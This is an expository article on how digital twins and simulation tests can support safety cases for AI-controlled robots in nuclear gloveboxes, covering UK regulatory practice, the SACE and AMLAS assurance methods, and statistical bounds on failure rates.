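# Digital twins as evidence that AI-controlled robots behave safely in hazardous work

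## Hazardous robotic work, AI controllers and digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of one physical system, which engineers update with data from that system to keep the two matched. In robotics, the twin usually models a robot and its workplace. Before sending a robot into a place too dangerous for people, developers can test it in the twin thousands of times and simulate accidents that nobody would stage in reality. They and the regulators who must approve the work then have to decide how far good results in the twin support claims about the real robot. This decision has become harder because developers increasingly train the software that controls these robots instead of writing it by hand.

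### Why robots, and why real trials are few

Much of the demand for robots in hazardous work comes from nuclear clean-up. A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with a window and heavy gloves fixed into its wall, which let a technician handle radioactive or toxic material without touching it. A punctured glove exposes the technician's hand and breaks the cabinet's seal. According to Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO*, a July 2025 account of a trial at its site in north-west England, hundreds of redundant gloveboxes await disposal there. Some are up to 60 years old and hard to reach, and they can still hold contaminated pipework, cables or sharp objects.

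*Digital Transformation of the Nuclear Industry* (Benkrid, Zahra and colleagues, 2025), a review of decommissioning and waste management, lists waste sorting, cutting, sampling and decontamination as routine jobs for robots, along with work in hot cells, the shielded rooms that hold material too radioactive to approach. The industry calls such work "5D": dirty, dangerous, difficult, dull and dear. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic glovebox with AI capability, then under development, and attributes the need for it to a shortage of trained operators and a growing inventory of nuclear material.

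Robots have so far had little practice in real hazardous workplaces. In the Sellafield trial, engineers spent months on design and off-site testing before they put a remotely operated arm into two active gloveboxes. Sellafield Ltd reports that the arm carried out a complex series of precise tasks and that the containment held. Because people operated the arm, the trial provides evidence about fitting a robot into an old glovebox but not about letting software control it.

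Such trials are rare for several reasons. Operators restrict access to nuclear plants because of the hazards and to protect confidentiality, and errors in control software can wreck hardware or injure people, as Do, Zebrowitz and colleagues noted in *iFANnpp* (2024). Radiation degrades many components, so even a robot with a long record in other industries has to qualify again for nuclear use, and Benkrid and colleagues call for more facilities where it could do so. A robot that enters an active box may not be retrievable, and if it is, somebody must decontaminate it or find a disposal route for it. Some trials cannot be run at all, because no operator will breach a box of radioactive material to find out how the robot copes. A mock-up, which is a physical replica of the workplace without the hazard, avoids some of these problems, but trials in it still run no faster than a real machine,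 and each collision damages real parts.

### The robotic glovebox

In 2023, two of the UK's nuclear regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, used a robotic glovebox as a test case in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and companies work through how a new technology might reach deployment. Their report on the pilot, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, describes a robot that would process a highly radioactive material, possibly while holding tools in its arms. Technicians now process the material by hand, which takes a great deal of labour.

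The regulators did not name the material, but one worry on the participants' list suggests that it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The participants asked whether the robot might cause a criticality, which is a self-sustaining chain reaction, either because the arm is strong enough to change the material's form or because it brings in a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and so makes a chain reaction easier.

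The sandbox participants identified two main hazards, a leak of material into the environment, which would also create a large amount of radioactive waste, and harm to the operator. Both depend largely on force. Manufacturers designed the old gloveboxes for human hands, and an industrial arm can push much harder, so the participants wanted evidence comparing the greatest force the arm can exert with what the glovebox can withstand. For autonomous operation, they identified the key engineering change as replacing the glovebox with a containment that can withstand every force a faulty arm might plausibly apply.

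The AI can have more or less authority over the arms. In supervisory mode, a person drives them from a distance, and the AI pushes back through the hand controls when a movement risks a collision or another danger. In autonomous mode, the robot carries out a whole mission by itself while a person supervises remotely. If the AI misses an obstacle in autonomous mode, the arm will hit it, but in supervisory mode an attentive person is still in control of the arm. ONR and the Environment Agency therefore want a separate hazard analysis for each mode of deployment.

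### AI controllers

A traditional factory robot repeats movements that a programmer has specified. This works when every part arrives in the same place, but loose cable in a sixty-year-old glovebox has no fixed position. This is why there is interest in AI controllers, which are learned software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Roboticists call such a controller a policy.

Developers train controllers in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so high-scoring actions become more likely. The early attempts are often close to random, which is a good reason to run them in simulation. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by driving the robot remotely, and the algorithm adjusts the controller to reproduce what they did.

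Many projects mix the two. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBridge*, built digital twins of laboratory tasks, pretrained a controller in them with simulated demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and then refined it on the real robot with a person in the loop. Across five real tasks, the controller reached a mean success rate of 98% after at most 25 minutes of real interaction per task. That learning speed is impressive, but the result would need more detail to serve as safety evidence, because a success rate counts finished tasks, and a harmless miss lowers it as much as a dropped vial of something toxic. Nuclear researchers are also interested in these methods. Imrie and Stefanakos (2025), in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, review a University of York project on the assurance of reinforcement learning, and the university's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning*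 (2025) records a demonstration of the project's work on a robotic arm to regulators and industry.

The most prominent recent controllers are vision-language-action models. As *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains, developers take a vision-language model, which is a neural network trained on images and text, and train it further to output robot actions. The widely used π0 family joins such a network to a smaller "action expert", which generates a chunk of continuous movement at a time. The model receives a user's instruction in ordinary language and images from cameras, then outputs the next chunk. Depending on how the developers run it, the arm may carry out much of a chunk before the network processes a new image, a delay that matters in a cramped box.

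General-purpose language models have also begun to direct robots by choosing among learned skills or writing control code. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes a system entered in a contest held in simulation. The system uses an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 of its tasks, because the agent could solve some tasks that the learned policy could not.

An inspector cannot find out what any of these controllers will do by reading its code, which for a neural network mostly describes multiplications and additions. The behaviour depends on the parameters, the numbers set by training, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes vision-language-action models to 552 billion of them. No single parameter corresponds to a rule such as a limit on force. The model may also contain no explicit forecast of what an action will lead to. Most vision-language-action models learn to map images and instructions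 directly to actions, as *DSWAM* (2026) points out, and their training bears only indirectly on how the scene changes when the robot intervenes. ONR and the Environment Agency concluded that it may be prudent to treat the AI component as a black box. The inspector therefore has to run the controller and measure what the robot does.

### The safety case

UK nuclear regulators mostly set goals and leave the operator to demonstrate that it meets them. The operator does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The consultancy Adelard wrote a mock safety case for the sandbox, and its layout is typical. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Two claims support it. The first is that the requirements are the right ones, so that a system which meets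 them is acceptable, and the second is that this system meets them. Adelard split the second claim into two parts, that the system meets the requirements initially and that it will meet them in the future. Each claim must ultimately rest on evidence such as tests, analyses and operating records. This format lets a sceptic trace the argument down from the top claim and identify where it fails.

### What makes a model a twin

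The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 at NASA, where engineers wanted a simulation that would mirror the life of an individual vehicle with the help of its sensor data. It has since spread to wind farms, hospitals and cities, and has lost precision on the way. National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US science academies on research needs in the field, offers the fullest definition. A digital twin is there a "set of virtual information constructs" that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of some system. It has to satisfy four further conditions:

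- data from the physical counterpart update it dynamically;
- it can predict, which means that it yields results beyond the data already in hand;
- it informs decisions that have some value;
- information passes in both directions between the virtual and the physical.

An older scheme is based only on the flow of data. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the manufacturing literature by how closely each virtual object was integrated with its physical counterpart, and distinguished a digital model, a digital shadow and a digital twin. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the lower levels with a car. A computer-aided design drawing is a model, and a dashboard showing current speed and mileage is a shadow. The scheme applies to a glovebox as follows.

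| Level | Automated data from the real glovebox | Automated data back to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | No | No | An engineer builds a simulated glovebox and edits it by hand |
| Digital shadow | Yes | No | Joint angles, forces and camera images stream in and update the simulated glovebox |
| Digital twin | Yes | Yes | The updated simulation also sends commands or limits to the real arm |

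Kritzinger and colleagues found plenty of models and shadows in print, and few twins.

The two definitions disagree about cases that matter here. Kritzinger requires the return flow to be automatic. The National Academies allow a person to carry out the return step, and allow the cycle to be slow, so a model of an aircraft engine that engineers update after each flight and then consult about maintenance still qualifies. If a glovebox's sensors feed a simulation, and an engineer reads the results and decides whether to change the arm's speed limit, the system is a digital twin under the National Academies' definition but only a digital shadow under Kritzinger's. This setup is realistic because nuclear sites often isolate their control systems from outside networks to defend against cyber-attack. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), on Purdue University's research reactor, describes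 a one-way flow as typical of such facilities.

For a safety argument, data flowing from the real glovebox into the simulation matter more than data flowing back, because only they justify using the simulation to draw conclusions about that glovebox. The link back to the robot makes the twin more useful but also adds a hazard, since an inaccurate twin can then move a real arm. Where the subject is evidence, it is therefore reasonable to call a model of a particular robot and workplace a digital twin as long as engineers use data from them to keep it matched to them, even if the model sends nothing back. A simulation that isn't matched to a real robot and workplace in this way is just a synthetic environment, the general term for any simulation in which developers train or test a controller.

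Appearance is a poor guide to the difference. *Digital Twin* (2019), a review of the field, lists as common misconceptions that a twin must be an exact 3D model of its object and that it is only a 3D model. The National Academies call for the virtual representation to be fit for purpose, with a level of detail suited to the decision. If the decision is whether the arm could crack the glovebox window, a plain grey scene with accurate forces is more useful than a photorealistic one with guessed forces.

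### The parts of a robot twin

A twin of a robotic glovebox needs at least six parts. The first is geometry, meaning the shape and position of the box, the arms, the tools and any loose objects inside. Sun and colleagues obtained theirs partly from 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They had to combine it with a physics simulation because the reconstruction captures appearance but not weight or friction. The second part is therefore contact physics, which determines whether a can slips from the gripper, how a cable bends and how hard the wrist presses on the wall. Nearly every hazardous event in a glovebox begins with a contact.

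The sensor model produces the controller's inputs, such as camera images with realistic glare from a window or force readings with realistic noise. The actuator model turns the controller's commands into simulated motion, with the delays and limits of the real motors. With both models, developers can connect the real robot's controller to the simulation unchanged. If either model is crude, the simulated robot differs from the real one, and the test is weaker evidence of how the real robot will behave.

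Ordinary robot simulators tend to lack the hazard field, a map of the radiation, heat or contamination at each point in the workplace. Without it, a simulated run can show that the arm spilled some powder but not what dose resulted or where the contamination went. The last part is the data link, which brings in measurements from the real glovebox and adjusts the other five parts to match them.

The National Academies provide terms for what passes along that link. Parameters describe lasting attributes, such as the stiffness of a joint. States are quantities the model solves for over time, such as the position of the arm. Quantities of interest are those a decision depends on, and for the glovebox an obvious candidate is the peak force on the containment. Engineers can measure some parameters directly but must estimate the rest from data, and in a worn machine the parameters drift.

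The nuclear plant model iFANnpp has several of these parts but lacks the one that matters most here. Do and colleagues built it at the Georgia Institute of Technology using the video game engine Unreal Engine 5. It covers an entire pressurised-water power plant and includes wheeled, four-legged, humanoid and flying robots and a simulated thermal camera. The 3D plant exchanges data with a separate program that simulates the reactor's physics. When a user opens a valve in the 3D plant, the program computes the effect on pressures and temperatures, and the 3D plant changes to match. Its successor, described in *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026), adds simulated radiation and a standard interface for reinforcement learning.

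Yet the system at the other end of the connection is also software. Do and colleagues observe that the same connection could serve a physical plant. Until it does, iFANnpp is a digital model on Kritzinger's scheme, however fast the data flow. The 2026 paper argues that real-time exchange with the simulator justifies the system for use before deployment. That conclusion is too hasty, because the exchange keeps two programs consistent with each other, and equations for fluids and heat cannot show whether a simulated gripper holds an object as a real one would. iFANnpp may still be a very good place to develop robots. *The Ballad of the Bots* (Simmons, Bremner and colleagues, 2024) more candidly calls its virtual nuclear chamber, which had no real chamber or robots behind it, a "simulated twin".

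### Three doubtful cases

Suppose that a developer builds a glovebox in Gazebo, a free and widely used robot simulator, and never updates it from the real one. This simulation is a digital model, in the terms that *Implementation Analysis of Collaborative Robot Digital Twins in Physics Engines* (2025) applies to robots, because nothing connects it to the real glovebox. If the developer measured the real box carefully in January, the model may predict the arm's behaviour in February as well as any twin could. But if a joint then wears or a technician moves a shelf, the model may become inaccurate, and nothing would reveal this. Tests in the model are therefore evidence about the glovebox as it was in January, and someone has to argue separately that it has not changed significantly since.

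A model of a contaminated cell based on decades-old plans looks more like a twin because it represents a particular place, but plans show what someone meant to build, so they are at best a first draft. Simmons and colleagues, who worked with Sellafield Ltd on such a scenario, report that the exact physical and environmental conditions of many legacy sites are unknown. The remedy under development is to send in semi-autonomous robots with sensors and build the twin from what they record. Such surveys seldom reach everything, so the result may combine a twin of the scanned areas with a model of the rest. Test results are then stronger evidence when the simulated arm was working in a scanned area.

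The last case is a neural network that generates video. Trained on footage of robots at work, it can take a picture and a proposed action and generate video of what might happen next. It contains no explicit geometry or contact physics, only regularities learned from the footage. *World Action Agent* (2026) notes that tying learned visual dynamics to executable control still requires robot data and aligning the video with actions. The network does not meet the definition of a digital twin because it corresponds to no particular robot or workplace, and because nobody can read a force or a radiation dose directly from its pictures. Its learned physics does not disqualify it, since the National Academies expressly allow machine-learning models as components of a twin. If engineers trained it further on one glovebox, kept updating it with data from that glovebox and added outputs for force, it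 would begin to qualify, though whether to trust it would be a separate question, as it is for any twin.

### Two uses as evidence

Participants in the 2023 sandbox mentioned two roles for twins, which correspond to the two halves of Adelard's claim about requirements. The first is testing before deployment, which supports the claim that the system initially meets its requirements. Developers run the controller in the twin through chosen scenarios, each of which specifies the objects, starting positions, disturbances and faults. They can drop the can, blind a camera or jam a joint as often as they like. Regulators have reason to want such evidence, because the participants did not think anyone could currently put a reliability figure on the AI component itself.

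In its other role, the twin runs alongside the robot at work, receives the same commands, and predicts the sensor readings. ONR and the Environment Agency list "digital twin comparators" among the independent checks that could challenge an AI system in operation, along with conventional systems and voting among several models. Some developers also let the twin intervene. The twin used by RAICo, a British nuclear robotics collaboration, can alter an operator's commands before they reach the robot (Salivio, *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work*, 2026). Comparing the twin's predictions with the actual readings helps test the claim that the system will keep meeting its requirements. If the two start to diverge, the robot, the glovebox or the twin has changed since approval, and someone has to find out which.

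## The argument from tests in a twin to safety in the real workplace

Suppose that an AI controller completes 10,000 runs in the twin of a glovebox without cracking the window or dropping a sample. The developer would like to conclude that the real arm will be safe in the real box. That conclusion does not follow from the runs alone. It needs five premises:

1. The safety requirements capture the harms that matter.
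2. The scenarios tested represent the operating envelope, which is the range of conditions in which the robot is permitted to work.
3. For the quantities that decide safety, such as the peak force on the wall, the twin responds as reality does.
4. The controller, software and hardware timing in the test are the ones the operator deploys.
5. Failures in the twin were rare enough.

If all five are true, it is reasonable to conclude that the real robot is acceptably safe. Any one of them can be false while the other four are true, and a glovebox offers examples of each.

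Requirements can leave out a harm. Suppose they limit the force on the walls and forbid drops, but don't limit how much fissile material the robot may gather in one place. A controller that piled the samples together would pass every run while bringing the box closer to criticality.

The test scenarios can miss part of the job. Imrie and Stefanakos report that researchers at the University of York analysed a robotic arm for glovebox work on the assumption that somebody disentangles the objects before the arm handles them. This is a legitimate way to limit the operating envelope, but if developers test only with separate objects and the operator later uses the robot on a heap of cable, the tests do not cover that work.

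The twin can also respond differently from the real arm. Operators often put a sleeve over a robot when they insert it into an existing glovebox, to keep contamination off the robot and maintain containment, according to *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). A sleeve may drag on the joints or catch on a fitting, and a twin of the bare arm would show neither. The difference may also grow over time as radiation damages the arm.

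Differences in timing are easy to overlook. Many simulators pause the simulated world while the controller computes, but a real arm keeps moving. At 25 centimetres a second, the gripper travels five centimetres further if the controller reacts a fifth of a second later, and that may be all the clearance in a crowded box. UK nuclear practice already accounts for this problem in ordinary software. Anderson and Dennis (2023) explain in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* that the regulator expects an independent check of the final software on its target hardware, in addition to evidence that the developer followed a good process.

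A failure rate that looks low can still be too high. If the twin shows one containment breach in 1,000 runs, and the real robot performs 50 tasks a day, the operator should expect a breach about every 20 days.

Using more computing to run the same scenarios ten times as often gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the twin, but it does not help establish whether the sleeve drags.

### Finding failures and estimating safety

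The five premises are hard to establish, but developers do not need them when they use the twin to look for faults that they can then check physically. For example, if the twin shows the arm striking its own mounting frame while carrying a long tool, engineers can repeat the scenario slowly on a mock-up with a dummy load. If the arm hits the frame there too, they have found a real fault, even if the scenario was not typical and the twin is inaccurate about everything else. Otherwise, they have spent an afternoon on the test and learned something about the twin.

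A single failure can show that a controller is unsafe in some situation, but no single run in a clean record can show that it is safe in general. Engineers can repeat some of the successful runs on the mock-up, but the claim of safety also covers all the runs they do not repeat, and for those they have to rely on the argument's premises.

This makes searching for failures the more secure use of a twin, and it has precedents. The University of York reports that the team on CSI:Cobot, a project on robots that work close to people, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, developed an approach that uses a digital twin to help identify hazardous occurrences. In destructive testing, engineers deliberately find out when a system fails. Imrie told an industry forum that such tests are invaluable because their data help to show that the developers understand the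 system's behaviour.

The search cannot reveal a failure that the sleeve causes if the twin has no model of the sleeve. A false alarm can also do harm, if retraining the controller to avoid an impossible accident makes it worse at something else. And when testers choose scenarios because they are difficult, the proportion that fail is not an estimate of how often the robot will fail at work.

A long, determined search that finds no failures is some evidence of safety, but only as a clean record. Its value depends on whether the search covered the operating envelope and whether the twin would have shown a failure if there was one, which are two of the argument's premises.

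### SACE and the robotic glovebox

A safety case has to support each premise with evidence, and the University of York has published two methods for organising that work. SACE covers the whole autonomous system, and AMLAS covers its machine-learning components.

SACE is meant to help developers build the safety argument, and collect the evidence for it, while the system is still under development. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and divides it into one claim about operation inside the defined operating context and another about operation outside it. The process has eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept",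 which specifies how the system must behave to control those hazards. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, manage hazardous failures, plan for operation outside the defined context and verify the system.

A developer would defend the premises about requirements and scenarios in the early stages. SACE requires the developer to list the hazardous scenarios and argue that the list is complete and correct. It helps less with the premise about rarity, because it assumes that somebody has already settled on an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". The threshold for the twin's failure rate therefore has to come from elsewhere.

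Mulvana and colleagues tried SACE on an existing modified glovebox with two collaborative robot arms. They imagined adding an AI system that would locate a sample and take it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. For each decision the AI would make, they listed its options and compared the true state of the box with the state its software might have recorded. Hazards arise where the two differ. In one scenario, an arm carrying an object continues along its path when its mounting frame is in the way. That could damage the frame and breach the containment, so they wrote a requirement that the travelling arm "shall maintain safe separation" from the frame. In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached and spreads contamination.

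A tester can turn either of these directly into scenarios for a twin, so the method evidently produces usable material. Its coverage is harder to judge. The full robot had so many possible uses that the team limited the study to four: travelling to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. The team considered these representative of many of the others, but some tasks received no hazard analysis. The team also found that SACE gave no guidance on how to validate that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, so they relied on peer review. The 2026 revision mainly changed the verification stage, so this gap probably remains.

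This gap is serious for an argument from twin tests, because a condition that nobody thought of during the analysis will probably be missing from the test scenarios too, and a clean record will not show that it is missing. The glovebox is at least a favourable case, because operators control its lighting, pressure and humidity. However, Mulvana and colleagues acknowledge that their control over the environment and the size and shape of the objects may not be representative of a final deployment.

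When they wrote, the project was about 40% complete, and they expected a safety case for the AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance in the short term. They also concluded that SACE cannot be applied once the hardware has been chosen or built, because the analysis is supposed to shape the design. This is a problem for legacy gloveboxes and for their own study, which began with two arms already in place. Their most useful finding may be that predefined automated behaviour could easily have replaced the AI's decisions in a significant number of cases, which would leave fewer decisions to test in the twin.

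### The six stages of AMLAS

A learned component will still have to meet some of the requirements. Keeping clear of the mounting frame, for example, may depend on a vision system that recognises the frame. For these requirements, the developer moves from SACE to AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, and a developer can return to an earlier one whenever a later one reveals a problem. It also involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, counts 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. The last column of the table applies the stages to a robot with a twin.

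| Stage | What the developer does | What a twin can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Allocates some of the system's safety requirements to the learned component | Little, since the work rests on hazard analysis |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | A simulated trial of whether a system that meets the requirements would be safe |
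| 3. Data management | Specifies and gathers relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Data on situations that nobody can sample in reality |
| 4. Model learning | Trains the model and tests it internally | A place to train and to run the internal tests |
| 5. Model verification | Has the model checked independently, with data that its developers have not seen | Fresh scenarios for the independent tests |
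| 6. Model deployment | Integrates the model into the system and tests the result in operational scenarios | Integration tests, with or without real hardware attached |

At two of these stages, the argument assumes that the twin responds as reality does. At verification, if the testers have not used the target system, the developer must show that the test platform and environment sufficiently represent the operational platform. At deployment, the developer must show the same of any simulator used for integration testing. Hawkins and colleagues, who set these requirements, warn that a robot's mapping software can perform very differently in Gazebo and on a real machine, partly because simulators often neglect sensor noise such as reflections. They also say that friction that changes with wear is very difficult to simulate, and recommend real tests or tests in which real hardware is connected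 to a simulation.

But they do not explain how to show that a simulator is representative enough, and they expressly leave the claim at the verification stage undeveloped. An assessor who follows AMLAS will therefore know where the evidence about the twin belongs and can notice if it is missing, but will need other methods to judge it. The guidance gives more practical help with the premise about deployed software and timing. It calls for checks that the target computer can run the model, that sensor data arrive in time, and that the slowest response stays within its limit in every scenario.

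AMLAS also has a problem with reinforcement learning, because it was designed mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled data, and a controller trained by trial and error has no such set. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts the method by replacing the data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the system. The simulator becomes the source of data, so the requirements for data apply to it. It must reproduce real dynamics accurately, cover the operating environment and give the controller the kind of input it will receive when deployed.

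The method is demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle, which has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. The requirements were a success rate of at least 60%, no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and a collision rate of no more than 10%. The verification team ran 500 trials with random starting positions, then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

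| | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.51 steps | 23.48 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The controller appeared to meet all three requirements in the random trials. It missed two of them in the trials near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise re-examining the three plans. The controller was the same in both sets of trials, so the result depended on which scenarios the testers chose. If the real vehicle often started near obstacles, the random trials would have given false reassurance.

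The random trials were not very reassuring to begin with. With 500 trials, the sampling error on a success rate of 60.8% is about four percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones covers every mission, but between the hazard analysis and the results it became a limit on the mean. A mean of 15.51 steps is compatible with many missions that exceed 20.

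The example also assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. That is harmless in a demonstration with no real vehicle, but the demonstration therefore does not test the hardest premise, that the simulator matches reality. Producing evidence for a physical robot trained in simulation is a problem that Imrie and colleagues left for future work.

### From a hazard to a test

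York's AID project, which Imrie and Stefanakos review, came closer to reproducing the glovebox. The team set up an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper and two 3D cameras, added a makeshift glass wall to cause visual problems, and 3D-printed imitation fuel pellets. They then built a simulated copy of the whole physical rig in Gazebo.

The team used two methods to analyze the hazards. In a functional failure analysis, analysts go through the system's functions, such as sorting objects, and work out how each could fail and how severe the consequences would be. Putting an object in the wrong place is a sorting failure, and it is more severe if a radioactive object goes into a bin for clean waste. The second method was a software version of HAZOP, the hazard and operability study long used in the chemical industry. Analysts take a signal in the software and consider what would happen if it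 were missing, late or wrong. The team used both analyses to derive top-level safety requirements, which include classifying and placing objects correctly, handling them safely, and preserving the integrity of the glovebox.

The steps below use invented figures to show how such a requirement leads to a test. The example is a joint that moves faster than intended.

The analyst begins with the speed of the elbow joint and asks what happens if it is too high. The arm may reach the wall before the controller can correct it. The arm also hits harder, because doubling the speed of a joint quadruples the energy of its motion. The wall may crack, so the hazard falls under the requirement to preserve the glovebox. That requirement is too vague to test, so a safety engineer might translate it into a rule that no part of the arm may exceed 10 centimetres a second within 5 centimetres of a wall.

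An independent team then writes scenarios to stress-test this rule. Some start with the gripper close to the glass, others with a heavy load, and in a few the joint moves 50% faster than commanded. For every run, the twin records the highest speed near a wall and the peak force of any contact. The team reports the worst values as well as the averages, for the reason illustrated by the delivery vehicle. They repeat some of the runs on a physical rig with a dummy wall, including some that were safe in the twin.

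How far we can trust the twin's results depends on what causes the excess speed. If the controller itself commands too high a speed, the test mainly needs realistic sensor inputs, because the error lies in software that the twin runs unchanged. If the command is correct but the joint exceeds it, the result depends on how well the twin models a faulty motor, and few developers will have much data on that. Imrie and Stefanakos expect the case for a simulator to include evidence of how accurate its physics engine is and how closely the simulated set-up matches the physical one. Developers would need much more of that evidence for a motor fault than for a controller fault.

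The project ended with a workshop where researchers, companies and regulators showed interest in end-to-end demonstrator projects. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps between the assurance available for AI-based autonomous systems and that expected of conventional safety-critical ones. It proposes a combination of extensions to existing methods that may partly close them.

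### Asking less of the AI

A separate device could enforce the speed limit instead of the AI, by cutting the power whenever a joint moves too fast. Anderson and Dennis argue for this kind of solution in their safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond. In 2023, they judged it infeasible to base a safety claim on the robot's machine-learning components. They prefer to surround the robot with whiskers that, on touching something, trip switches that cut the power to the propellers. This crude guard stops the robot in situations where a more sophisticated system would steer away, but an engineer can analyse it completely and quantify its reliability.

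In a glovebox, a guard on joint speed would make the safety argument depend much less on twin tests of that hazard. The guard would not stop an arm from gently placing a sample in the wrong container or grasping it with the wrong tool. Other simple guards, such as a switch that confirms which tool is attached, may catch some of those errors. Where no such guard exists, safety depends on the AI's judgement, and the developer again needs all five premises.

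Twin tests are still useful when the robot has a good guard. Anderson and Dennis point out that a guard which operates too often will wear out, or tempt the operator to ignore or disable it, so the developer still needs a modest claim about how often the robot triggers it. Twin tests are much better suited to supporting that claim. If the twin's estimate were too low, the robot would stop more often than expected, which the operator would notice within weeks, and the guard would still protect the wall.

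## How many tests, and which ones

A developer might make the modest claim that the robot will trigger such a guard in no more than 1 task in 1,000. Even if the developer runs the controller in the twin and sees no trips, they still have to decide how many runs are enough and which scenarios to include. Both questions have fairly precise answers if the twin is perfectly accurate, which we will assume for now.

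### The bound from a clean record

Count a run as a failure if it breaks the requirement under test, and let p be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely, and the usual threshold is 5%. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

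p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the general bound for a confidence level of 1 − α, which is 1 − α^(1/n). The approximation ln(1/α)/n is always slightly too high, which is the safe direction. The table gives the approximate number of clean runs each claim needs.

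| Claim | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 70 | 300 | 460 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Two of these figures appear in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors. It calls for high confidence, such as 99%, when the tests help to justify the equipment, and allows 50% when the result is only used in a model of the plant's overall risk. Engineers have tested on this scale before. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, they put the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence.

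The confidence level is a property of the test procedure, and developers can easily invalidate it by testing new versions until one passes. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a developer tests 20 versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In nuclear practice, as Bishop and Povyakalo explain, a team that sees a failure corrects the software and restarts the count from zero. Developers who retrain a controller after a failure should also restart the count, using new scenarios, and report how many versions they tested.

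Repeating a set of tests takes little time in a simulator. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a preprint from the company AgentAI, reports 30,000 simulated pick-and-place runs in under 14 hours on a single workstation. A real glovebox robot that performs 50 tasks a day would need 600 working days for the same number, and 60 days for the 3,000 runs needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each new version of the controller would need the same number of days again, and any broken grippers would add to the cost.

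### When runs count as independent

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but many runs in a simulator may not be. Suppose a developer builds 300 layouts of the glovebox and runs each one 100 times with slightly different camera noise. If the layout determines almost every outcome, the 30,000 runs carry little more information than 300 would, and the bound is close to 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

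Statistical testing also suits robots less well than the systems engineers devised it for. ONR restricts it to systems that act on demand, and requires every test to start with the system in an identical state. A reactor protection system meets both conditions, because it acts only when a fault occurs, shuts the reactor down and is then reset. A glovebox robot acts continuously, and each task begins in whatever state the last one left. The developer can treat each task as a demand, but then has to draw its starting state at random from those in which real tasks begin. Alternatively, the developer can simulate whole shifts and count those. At 50 tasks a shift, 3,000 failure-free shifts would require 150,000 failure-free tasks.

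Somebody also has to decide whether each run succeeded. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that this is relatively easy for a reactor, since every simulated fault should end in a shutdown. In the glovebox, the scoring software has to detect drops, excessive forces, misplaced objects and dangerous buildups of material, and any failure it misses is recorded as a success.

### Where the scenarios come from

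As in the delivery-vehicle trials, the measured failure rate depends on the distribution of scenarios. In Kim's simulator, the same pre-programmed controller on the same arm succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 runs when he spread the runs evenly across the chosen ranges of friction, mass and other parameters. It succeeded in 63.9% of another 10,000 when he concentrated them in the region where success and failure were both common. Neither figure estimates how often the arm would succeed in a factory, because neither distribution came from a factory's workload.

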